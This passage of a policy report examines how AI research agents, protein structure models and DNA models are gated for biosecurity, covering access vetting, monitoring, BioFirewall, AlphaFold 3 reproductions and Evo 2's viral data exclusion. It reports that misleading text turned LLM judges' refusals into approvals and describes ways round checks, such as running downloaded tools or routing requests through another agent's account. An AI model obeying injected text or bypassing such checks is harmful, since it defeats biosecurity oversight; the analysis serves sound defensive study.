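Several groups still lack access. Anthropic offers Mythos to "vetted organizations", which excludes people who have only personal accounts, like the virologist in Taiwan. Scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve can't use its models legitimately, however good their credentials. Weber would consider this exclusion the purpose of the policy, but it means that a civilian scientist working on a local disease in one of those countries is penalised for the actions of a government.

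Approved users accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer blocks. By default, Anthropic keeps the data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Without records, it would struggle to notice a change in behaviour that might mean someone had stolen a customer's login. Some of the users it banned had reached Claude through services that kept no data. But during a six-month authorisation, reviewers could look back at only the last 30 days of work at any one time, about a sixth of the whole period, unless Anthropic keeps suspicious material for longer.

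Thirty days may seem too long to a drug company, whose requests can contain unpublished compounds or patient data. Many businesses have also had contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and are monitored there automatically. Anthropic planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a no-storage arrangement can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic lists no such exception for life scientists.

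Customer-controlled storage should make the programme acceptable to more companies. It could also slow investigations, because a person usually has to read the surrounding work to assess an automated alert about a virology project, and the customer would hold that work. If the suspect works for the customer, Anthropic would be relying on the institution that vouched for them to help investigate.

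## Research agents and the design tools they call

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to models. A research agent combines a model with other software, much of which is free to download, so a company can control the agent without controlling the tools it calls. Google, for example, has kept access to Co-Scientist limited since introducing it as the "AI co-scientist" in February 2025.

### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

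A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and receives ranked hypotheses, a research overview and suggested experiments. A supervisor agent divides the work among six kinds of specialised agent, all of which use Google's Gemini models. The pseudocode in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) gives the main steps:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a scientific debate.
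2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, much as a journal's reviewer would.
3. A ranking agent enters the hypothesis in a tournament with a standard starting score and compares it with others, one pair at a time.
4. An evolution agent takes the top five hypotheses and refines or combines them.
5. A meta-review agent turns lessons from the debates into feedback for the other agents and writes the final overview.

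The sixth agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of the time.

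Some evidence suggests that the ratings track quality. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, found that higher-rated answers were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. Drugs that the system proposed for a type of leukaemia also inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests, although experts guided that work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that such tournaments usually amount to one language model grading another. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the reflection agent also reviews the safety of hypotheses. The same weakness therefore affects safety, because a Gemini model is checking a Gemini model's work.

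### Who can use Co-Scientist

Google first offered the system to research organisations through a Trusted Tester Program to learn more about the system's strengths and limitations. This made the programme closer to a beta test than a security check.

In May 2026 Google announced Hypothesis Generation, a version of Co-Scientist for individual researchers. Bayer Crop Science, the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the US national laboratories were already previewing an enterprise version, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). In July individuals still had to fill in an interest form, and Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* warned that this "does not guarantee access". In October Google announced that it would give 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and scientific tools, including AlphaFold 3 (Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists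 access to its frontier models* (2026)).

Google DeepMind tested Co-Scientist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, then built safety classifiers to flag unethical research goals. It is testing AlphaFold as a tool inside Co-Scientist only in selected collaborations. Since anyone can use the hosted AlphaFold 3 separately, this mainly restricts an agent's ability to run the two together automatically. A patient user could still copy a hypothesis from one to the other by hand.

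Other companies sell research agents as products, including Edison Scientific's Kosmos and Anthropic's Claude Science. Co-Scientist is closed, and scientists waiting for Hypothesis Generation can't start using it, but anyone can download the Claude Science app from Anthropic's *Claude Science beta* page and start at once. The restrictions in Claude Science come from whichever Claude model does the work, so a scientist may find, for example, that Fable won't design proteins.

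Google has published Co-Scientist's pseudocode, so a competent team could build something similar around another model even if access to Co-Scientist is restricted. The non-profit FutureHouse independently developed a comparable system, Robin, which Nature Asia presented alongside Google's. Torres (2026) reports in the newsletter *No. 023* that Google has extended Co-Scientist to full research cycles that include operating laboratory equipment. Such a system may need more oversight under NTI's framework.

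### Claude's protein design campaigns

Anthropic has published the best evidence on what an agent adds to free tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a protein and blocking it.

Anthropic's staff chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words, supplied a cloud computing account and ordered the finished designs from two outside laboratories. Claude researched each target, chose where the designs should bind, installed design tools from their public repositories, ran them and selected 30 designs per target. While it worked, staff only approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions.

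Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets, all except a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%), compared with 10–15% in a typical campaign, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

| Model and format | Time and computing budget | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 14 targets at once | 48 hours, $50,000 in total | 88 of 390 (22.6%) |
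| Mythos Preview, 14 targets at once | 48 hours, $50,000 in total | 104 of 390 (26.7%) |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, $10,000 per target | 158 of 450 (35.1%) |

Mythos Preview was a forerunner of the gated Mythos models, and Opus 4.8 was the fallback for ordinary Fable users in June. With the same time and budget, the two differed by 16 binders in 390 designs, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks. Restricting Mythos Preview, the stronger model, would therefore have withheld little binder-design ability, provided Opus 4.8's own safeguards allowed the request.

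Every design and prediction model in the campaigns was open-source. Licence terms ruled out AlphaFold 3, but its absence seems to have done little harm. On a public benchmark, a combination of three open models was better than AlphaFold 3 at identifying designs that bind, with an average precision of 0.66 against 0.55.

### Where the skill came from

If the tools were free, knowledge of how to combine them may have been the scarce resource. About a third of the prompt is scientific guidance, and the rest covers practical matters such as pacing the budget, delegating to sub-agents and checking results before reporting them. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) guesses that only a couple of thousand people could have written the prompt, because much of this knowledge had passed informally between laboratories. Anthropic has now published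 the prompt, so other agents can use it.

The computational biologist Claus Wilke (2026) argues instead in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* that the main advantage came from ESMFold2, a new open model that the prompt told Claude to use for scoring designs. Few protein designers had adopted it yet. Testing this would require running a campaign with the same prompt but without ESMFold2, or having a human expert run one with the same tools. Both explanations weaken the case for a scheme that restricts access only to the agent, since the prompt and ESMFold2 are public.

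Cost was a more effective barrier. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that $10,000 of computing per target was more than the vast majority of protein designers could spend. The total was higher because this figure excludes Claude's own usage, which Anthropic did not limit. Horsman estimates that laboratory testing probably added more than $100,000 across the project.

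The computing part of that barrier is shrinking. By September 2026, an internal Anthropic model had taken just under four weeks to make more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic is releasing the improved code. If every tool in a campaign ran four times as fast, the $10,000 would fall to about $2,500. Connecting the tools is also getting easier, because NVIDIA offers an open toolkit that packages biology models for use with any agent framework.

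Anthropic has since tried the approach with different collaborators. Its *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), published in October, reports that an internal model designed the binders from one prompt and four follow-ups. Anthropic developed these prompts with a financial research firm. Anthropic's own scientists took part, so the result doesn't show that amateurs can now run a binder design campaign.

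### Checking the agent, the tools or the data

A safeguard could examine an agent's work in several places, and each gives a different view.

| Place | What a check can examine | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The goal, the plan and the sequence of steps | Use another agent |
| Design tool | One input and its output | Run a downloaded copy |
| Data | Which restricted records the agent requests, and for whom | Work from public data |

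The agent's host has the fullest view of the work, so it can recognize when twenty harmless-looking steps add up to something worrying, or when an alarming step belongs to an ordinary vaccine project. But its checks don't apply to agents that people download and run themselves.

A tool's host sees much less. Ten different tools generated structures for the designs that Anthropic ordered, and other tools turned most of those structures into sequences, so no single host would have seen a whole campaign. The tools' developers would have seen nothing, because Claude ran its own copies. There are also many tools to cover. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, counted more than 2,600 specialised models across scientific disciplines, though many have nothing to do with biological risk. Checks on tools would become even less useful if general models could do the specialised work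 themselves. Ouyang, who tested Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's verification programme, argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models are further from this than recent results suggest.

Checking who can access data works even when the user runs the agent and every tool privately, provided the work needs non-public records. Claude's campaigns mostly didn't need them, because the published literature and public databases were enough. For sensitive records, an agent could follow the same access tiers as a person using the genetic database dbGaP, with a named researcher obtaining approval on its behalf. The approval would have to cover a whole project rather than each request to avoid constant interruptions.

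Agents complicate tiered data access because they pass on what they learn. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that AI scientists lack safe institutional frameworks for exchanging insights from sensitive or proprietary data. If an approved agent reads restricted records and sends its conclusions to an unapproved one, a check at the database would miss the transfer because the second agent never requested the data. A data tier therefore needs rules about what an agent may share as well as what it may read.

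Designs can also be checked later, when they reach a laboratory. Adaptyv, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, describes automated laboratories as the layer that turns digital designs into physical measurements. A laboratory can refuse an order whichever agent or tool produced it, but by then it may have only a sequence and no record of the plan behind it.

### BioFirewall

Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built BioFirewall, open-source software that checks agents' plans for changing the human genome before those plans reach a laboratory. It examines the DNA to be inserted, its location, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and its scale. It then allows the plan, refuses it or flags it for review. The software also issues a signed "design passport", keeps a log and supports different levels of access. NTI had recommended several of these measures,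 and Mahaboob Ali and colleagues know of no earlier system that implemented them all.

The software applies fixed rules to the structured parts of a plan and ignores the surrounding text, which protects it from persuasive wording. When Mahaboob Ali and colleagues had open-weight language models judge plans instead, misleading instructions in the text turned refusals into approvals.

In tests on harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, a classifier caught 72% of the toxin-like sequences (95% interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. The released software uses a simpler method than this classifier. The location check was only slightly better than chance at recognising genes where an insertion can cause cancer, scoring 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

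BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all of them came from three templates, so the test gives little information about how often it would block unfamiliar but legitimate work. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is *p* and the plans are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − *p*)^288. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 1% for *p*. If only the templates count as independent, the exponent is 3 and the upper limit rises to 63%.

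BioFirewall's scope is also narrow. It leaves checks for dangerous pathogen sequences to the companies that make DNA, and it is not meant to cover protein campaigns like Claude's. It relies on another program to convert the user's request accurately into a structured plan, so a false description could pass. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues have not shown that it works with independently developed agents. Because users can run their own agents without it, BioFirewall can stop a determined person only where a host or laboratory requires its approval.

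### Whose licence an agent uses

An agent can't sign a contract or face a penalty, so any licence has to belong to a person or an institution. In Claude's campaigns, for example, Anthropic cleared the tools' licences before naming the tools in the prompt, and a human operator supplied the accounts and credentials. Claude then delegated work to two layers of sub-agents, which is manageable when one company is responsible for all of them.

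Responsibility is harder to trace when a task leaves the institution. Tomašev and colleagues expect research agents to pass work along chains of people and other agents at different organisations. Suppose a university's agent has access to a gated model and hires a contractor's agent to analyse some results. If the contractor's agent can send requests through the university's account, the contractor has gained access to the model without being vetted. OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind forbid this kind of sharing. A workable rule would let an agent pass on only the permissions a task needs, and only to a recipient who qualifies for them. Those permissions would expire when the task ends.

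A host can enforce that rule only if each request identifies the accountable person, their institution, the approved project and every agent that handled the task. The host should also record the model version, since a developer can change a model's safeguards within weeks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically. Such reputations would help a host recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but a good record doesn't prove that the person now directing the agent is honest.

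The records must also resist tampering. BioFirewall links its log entries so that changing one breaks the links after it, but an administrator who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute the links. By default, the software also keeps its signing key in the same process as the screen, so a passport proves little to an outsider. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recommend keeping the key in a separate service and giving a second party a fingerprint of the log, but the released software does neither.

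Even accurate logs may be hard to use if each host holds only some of the records. The agent's host may have the plan, a tool's host may have the design, and a laboratory may have the order. A shared job number would let investigators connect these records, but it would also help companies piece together a laboratory's unpublished research. As a compromise, each host could keep its own records and release them only for an investigation of a specific job.

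## AlphaFold 3 and the open models that reproduced it

Claude's protein campaigns used open models instead of AlphaFold 3 because of its licence. Several teams built some of the open models now available by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its published description. The release dates of these reproductions show how long a restricted biological tool stayed ahead of its substitutes.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier model, predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. This matters for medicine because many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model on 428 proteins with a small molecule attached. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the molecule within 0.2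 nanometres (about the width of an atom) of its measured position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than standard docking software, even though only the docking software had information from the solved structure.

### Why researchers wanted more than a web server

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run, and without code or weights. Researchers could use the model only through a free web server, for non-commercial work, and were limited to ten predictions a day. The only small molecules the server accepted were those on a fixed list, so chemists couldn't try the model on a new drug-like molecule, although one of the paper's main claims was that it could predict how such molecules bind.

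Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He told GEN (*AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*) that the server could serve a cell biologist interested in one protein interaction, but that people who develop new methods need to run predictions in bulk. The paper's antibody results, for example, came from picking the best of 1,000 runs per target, each with a different random starting point. If each run counted as one prediction, repeating this for a single antibody would have taken 100 days under the server's daily limit.

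Dunbrack and nine other scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature* that nobody could verify the paper's claims through the server, and that turning the pseudocode into working software would waste months (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*). More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May. After the first 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They also doubled the server's daily limit to 20. Isomorphic Labs, the Google sister company that helped develop the model, announced the release of the code and weights on 11 November 2024, about six months after the paper appeared.

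*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) used the AlphaFold 3 weights to run the model 20,983 times and test whether its answers depend on the computer. Switching between two generations of Google's chips changed which structure ranked first in 18% of 300 predictions, though the structures themselves were nearly the same. Server users can't choose the chip, and at the present limit of 30 jobs a day, that many runs would take them nearly two years.

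### The terms for the weights

Researchers apply for the weights through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form. They give an institutional email address and the name and website of their organisation, which must be non-commercial. Google DeepMind aims to reply within two to three business days and decides at its sole discretion. Approved researchers accept four main conditions:

- They may not use the weights or the predictions for commercial work, including research on behalf of a company.
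- They may share the weights only within their own organisation.
- They may publish predictions, but must give notice that Google's terms apply to anyone who uses them.
- They may not use predictions to train a similar structure model, or let others do so.

Each copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the application. This could help Google trace a leak, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running the leaked copy.

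Under these rules, every AlphaFold 3 user on Boston University's shared computing cluster has to request, download and use a personal copy. The university's computing staff can't intervene if Google DeepMind refuses a request.

This procedure resembles the affiliation check that NTI's framework recommends for downloading a level 2 tool, but it excludes different people. Google turns away anyone who works for a company, including scientists at vaccine companies who would easily pass NTI's check. Excluding company employees makes sense only if the check is there to protect a business.

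Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial drug discovery, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, listed biosecurity among the factors the journal considers when authors withhold code. An opinion article in Undark points out that Google DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. John Jumper, one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

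AlphaFold 3 is poor evidence about whether gating prevents harm, since its developers thought there was little harm to prevent. It is much more useful for judging how quickly others can match a gated model.

### How long the reproductions took

The table counts months from the paper's publication in May 2024.

| Model and developer | Released | Months | Licence | Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
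| Chai-1, Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Web server with similar restrictions | Close |
| Boltz-1, a laboratory at MIT | November 2024 | 6 | Open | Lower |
| Protenix, ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | Open | Close |
| Boltz-2, the Boltz team | June 2025 | 13 | Open | Lower, but also predicts how strongly molecules bind |
| OpenFold3-preview, a consortium led from Columbia University | October 2025 | 17 | Open, including commercial use | Some differences remain |
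| Protenix-v1, ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 | Open (Apache 2.0) | Reportedly higher |

The judgements in the accuracy column vary in quality. "Close" is based on a general remark by Stephanie Wankowicz, the lead author of the protest letter, who said in October 2025 that other teams had "gotten close, but not super precise" (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). The verdicts on Boltz and Protenix-v1 come from *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). The licence entry for Chai-1 comes from BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*, which describes the model soon after its launch.

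A fair comparison needs models trained on structures from the same period, because newer training data may include the answers. According to *PoseX* (2025), a benchmark of docking methods, the first Protenix had the same data cut-off as AlphaFold 3. Protenix-v1 reportedly beat AlphaFold 3 with the same cut-off and model size. But small leads mean little in this field. Pazienza found that AlphaFold 3's own success rate could differ by up to 6.7 percentage points depending on the hardware and its software, though by at most 1.4 points on a second set of targets.

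The first substitute appeared after four months, before Google had released the weights to anyone. Boltz-1 came out nine days after the weights, so its developers must have done nearly all their work from the published description. Matching AlphaFold 3 took 21 months, if the report about Protenix-v1 is right. A drug company choosing between similar compounds may care about the last few points of accuracy, while someone with a cruder purpose might be satisfied with the first version that works. For a dangerous tool, it is probably safer to plan around four months than 21.

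Developers have continued to publish new structure models since then. *IntFold* (2025) describes one, and *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another, from ByteDance.

### Why other teams could rebuild it

Abramson and colleagues withheld AlphaFold 3's software but described the method in detail, publishing algorithms, network diagrams and training settings, including the amount of data in each training step and the sizes of the molecular fragments used at each stage. The protesters were right that turning this description into software would take months. It was also incomplete. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that only the developers knew some technical settings and small tricks. The description was enough to build a close copy, but matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy took further work.

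The training data were also available. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of about 200,000 experimentally measured structures that anyone may use for any purpose. It added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions, which other teams could generate themselves because AlphaFold 2 was open. Those teams didn't need AlphaFold 3's predictions, so the ban on training with them was little obstacle. Such a ban matters more when training on a model's outputs is the only practical way to reproduce its abilities.

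The computing was expensive, but a group could afford it. OpenFold's business manager told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing. Split among 37 contributors, that is about $460,000 each. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia professor who leads the project, estimated that the dataset alone had cost around $15 million. OpenFold publishes its training data, so the next team could avoid most of that expense, and people who only want to use the model pay none of it.

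Much of OpenFold's money came from drug companies that didn't want to depend on Google. By excluding commercial users, Google gave some of the richest potential users a reason to pay for a replacement. Access restrictions designed for biosecurity might last longer, because the developer could admit those companies after vetting, and they would have less reason to fund a rival. But if the additional users receive the weights, more copies could leak. The developer could also withhold the training method, though this would make it harder for other scientists to check.

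Many academics would still want an open version, whatever the reason for restricting access. AlQuraishi wanted to study where AlphaFold 3 succeeds and fails, which requires the weights, and to train new variants on private data. NTI's framework treats such purposes as legitimate grounds for full access. Granting that access might reduce the pressure to build a copy that anyone can download.

### ESM3's split release

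Google gives approved applicants the full AlphaFold 3, whereas EvolutionaryScale, an American company, withholds the weights of its protein model ESM3 and publishes a weaker version. According to Carter and Butchello, the company offers ESM3 through an API and makes the smaller version, ESM3-open, freely available for academic research.

EvolutionaryScale's approach protects better against copying. No outside researcher holds the larger model's weights, so a careless or dishonest user can't leak them. A university with AlphaFold 3's weights on its cluster has to trust everyone who can access the files.

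Researchers can inspect and adapt ESM3-open without asking permission, but what they learn may not apply to the larger model. To explain why it makes a particular mistake, they can only send it requests and study the answers.

Releasing a small model openly and hosting the large one prevents little misuse if the small model can do nearly everything the large one can. A wider gap in ability prevents more misuse, but scientists who have only the small model lose more. A developer can adjust this trade-off by making the open model smaller, and can also leave sensitive data out of its training. The split doesn't stop a rival from training and publishing an equally large model, as AlphaFold 3's competitors did.

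### Access to structure models in 2026

AlphaFold 3 remains restricted even though open models have largely caught up. The terms for its weights and predictions, last changed on 9 November 2024, still applied when Pazienza used the model in November 2026. The server now allows 30 jobs a day but still accepts small molecules only if they are on its list, according to the European Bioinformatics Institute's training guide *AlphaFold Server*. Google has applied similar conditions to AlphaGenome, its model for interpreting DNA. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid commercial use and, with some exceptions, bar training any machine learning model on AlphaGenome's predictions.

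Google DeepMind's documentation now lists AlphaFold 3's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, although the request form still describes the older non-commercial licence. A company may therefore run the code but needs weights from elsewhere. It could instead use one of the open reproductions, which are still improving. ByteDance's team published one of these, Protenix-v2, in April 2026, according to the references in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026).

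The next advantage may come from private data. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a molecule with drug-like properties, while drug companies hold thousands more privately. In October 2025, five of these companies announced that they would train OpenFold3 on their private structures. Each trains a copy on 4,000 to 8,000 examples, and a Berlin company, Apheris, combines the results without collecting the structures. Only the contributing companies will have access to the combined model. An outside team that followed the same published method could still fall short because it would lack the roughly 20,000 private examples.

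## Evo 2 and restricting the data instead of the model

A developer can publish a model's weights and still limit what the model can do by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The best-studied example is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California. Its developers released everything needed to run, alter or retrain it, but they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

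### An open model with a gap in its training

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next word. The Arc Institute built it with NVIDIA and several universities and trained the largest version on 9.3 trillion letters from across the tree of life. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), Evo 2 classified variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, as harmless or potentially harmful with over 90% accuracy.

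Evo 2 can also write new DNA. After further training, the Evo models designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post from March 2026, reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested in the lab worked. By then, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one site.

The gap covers all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms with cell nuclei, including people, animals, plants and fungi. Bacteriophages stayed in the training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they didn't want an open model to spread the ability to design human viruses. Their own tests suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in their proteins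 did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When the team tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the results were "effectively random". But they warned that further training could undo the protection, and they had published the weights and code needed to do it.

### How much ability came back

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested that warning in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model can predict the DNA of human viruses, rank mutations by their effect on viral proteins, and predict how lethal influenza strains are in mice. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, not the largest one, which has 40 billion.

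Further training on viral data restored the first ability quickly and cheaply for viruses closely related to those in the new data. Evo 2 then predicted their DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. For more distant relatives, the improvement was modest in one virus family and negligible in another.

Wei and colleagues report how well the model's ranking of mutations correlates with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Retraining raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Some of the ability was already in the released model, because they reached 0.159 on a similar test using information inside it, without retraining. On influenza they reached 0.46, and retraining improved that by only about 5%.

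These figures show a weakness in the filter more than a danger to the public. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranking. ESM 2 does about as well, so Evo 2 mostly caught up with a model that is also poor at this task. Part of the stronger-looking influenza result seems to come from fairly superficial features of the sequences, since a general language model with no training on DNA sequences scored about 0.26 on the same test. Influenza A was also the only virus with suitable data. Wei and colleagues don't think their results show a real-world threat, but they conclude that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

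Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Their team included Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who had also worked on Evo 2. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses absent from the model's training data, retraining lowered the median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55, still close to guessing. A control model retrained only on bacteriophages scored 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained models was not statistically significant.

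Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59 and a purpose-built tool scored 0.8. Someone who wanted this ability would do better with the existing tool, so for now the substitution test weakens the case for excluding the data more than retraining does.

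Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle to retraining. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, report that an AI engineer with no background in biology largely reproduced the retraining result in a weekend using a coding agent. They advise developers of powerful biological models to restrict access to vetted users as well as filtering data.

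### Models that never saw a virus

A model may still learn something about viruses even if viral genomes are removed from its training data. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu et al., 2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on 58,314 viral sequences. In one part of the benchmark, the models had to classify viruses and predict what kind of host they infect. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, for viruses from genera that were not in the examples used to prepare the models for the test.

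| Model | Viruses in its original training | Classifying the virus | Predicting the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with broad viral training | Many kinds | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 80.7 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Bacteriophages only | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| DNABERT-2 | None | 35.6 | 49.5 |
| BLAST (ordinary sequence search) | Not applicable | 47.7 | 92.5 |

Ye and colleagues found that viral training data generally mattered more than a model's size. A tiny model trained on a varied mixture, including viruses, scored 67.5% higher on average than a much larger model of the same design. AIDO.DNA-7B was an exception. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned about viruses from the remnants that ancient infections left in the genomes of other organisms. If so, a developer can't remove all viral information without also removing parts of those genomes.

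BLAST beat all the models in the table at predicting hosts, though, and the models were much worse at writing new sequences than at recognising viruses. Ye and colleagues compared the predicted shapes of 1,143 generated viral proteins with those of their natural counterparts, and only 22 had a broadly similar fold. The best matches tended to be short proteins and those from bacteriophages.

The Arc Institute still defends its decision. In its March 2026 post, it cites the original tests and calls harm to human cells from a designed bacteriophage highly unlikely. It also accepts that more capable models will need further safety work. This is a reasonable defence of the released model, but the original tests don't measure what someone could do with the model after retraining it.

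The exclusion also has a drawback, because a model that is bad at viruses is less useful for designing vaccines, as Black and colleagues point out. Vaccine researchers can retrain Evo 2, as the bacteriophage team did, but the developers can't limit retraining to vaccine researchers.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Each developer currently decides alone what to leave out. ESM3-open's developers removed viruses and select agents from its training data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, kept human viruses in and judged the risk to be low, partly because they made up only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set. Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky. She added that other people can retrain a model on the excluded data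 if those data remain online.

She and 11 colleagues therefore want to control the data at the source. Their paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal for some system of data access control, made after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Four of the 12 people who wrote the *Science* paper had joined that appeal. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the paper's framework, but the appeal is evidence of support for the general idea, not for these particular levels.

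A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), sorts new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | New data it would cover | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
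| 2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the specific use |
| 4 | Variants with enhanced transmissibility, severity or immune evasion, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

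At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. The operator would approve researchers and institutions through data access agreements. It would also stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so the scheme would restrict some models as well as data.

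Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. A laboratory's lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most concerning experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many US research rules, which apply only to institutions that take government money, these rules would also cover companies.

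The deadline and the right of appeal are responses to problems at the National Institutes of Health, where the committees that review requests for human genetic data can take months to answer. Some scientists find the committees' decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

### Whether dangerous data are scarce

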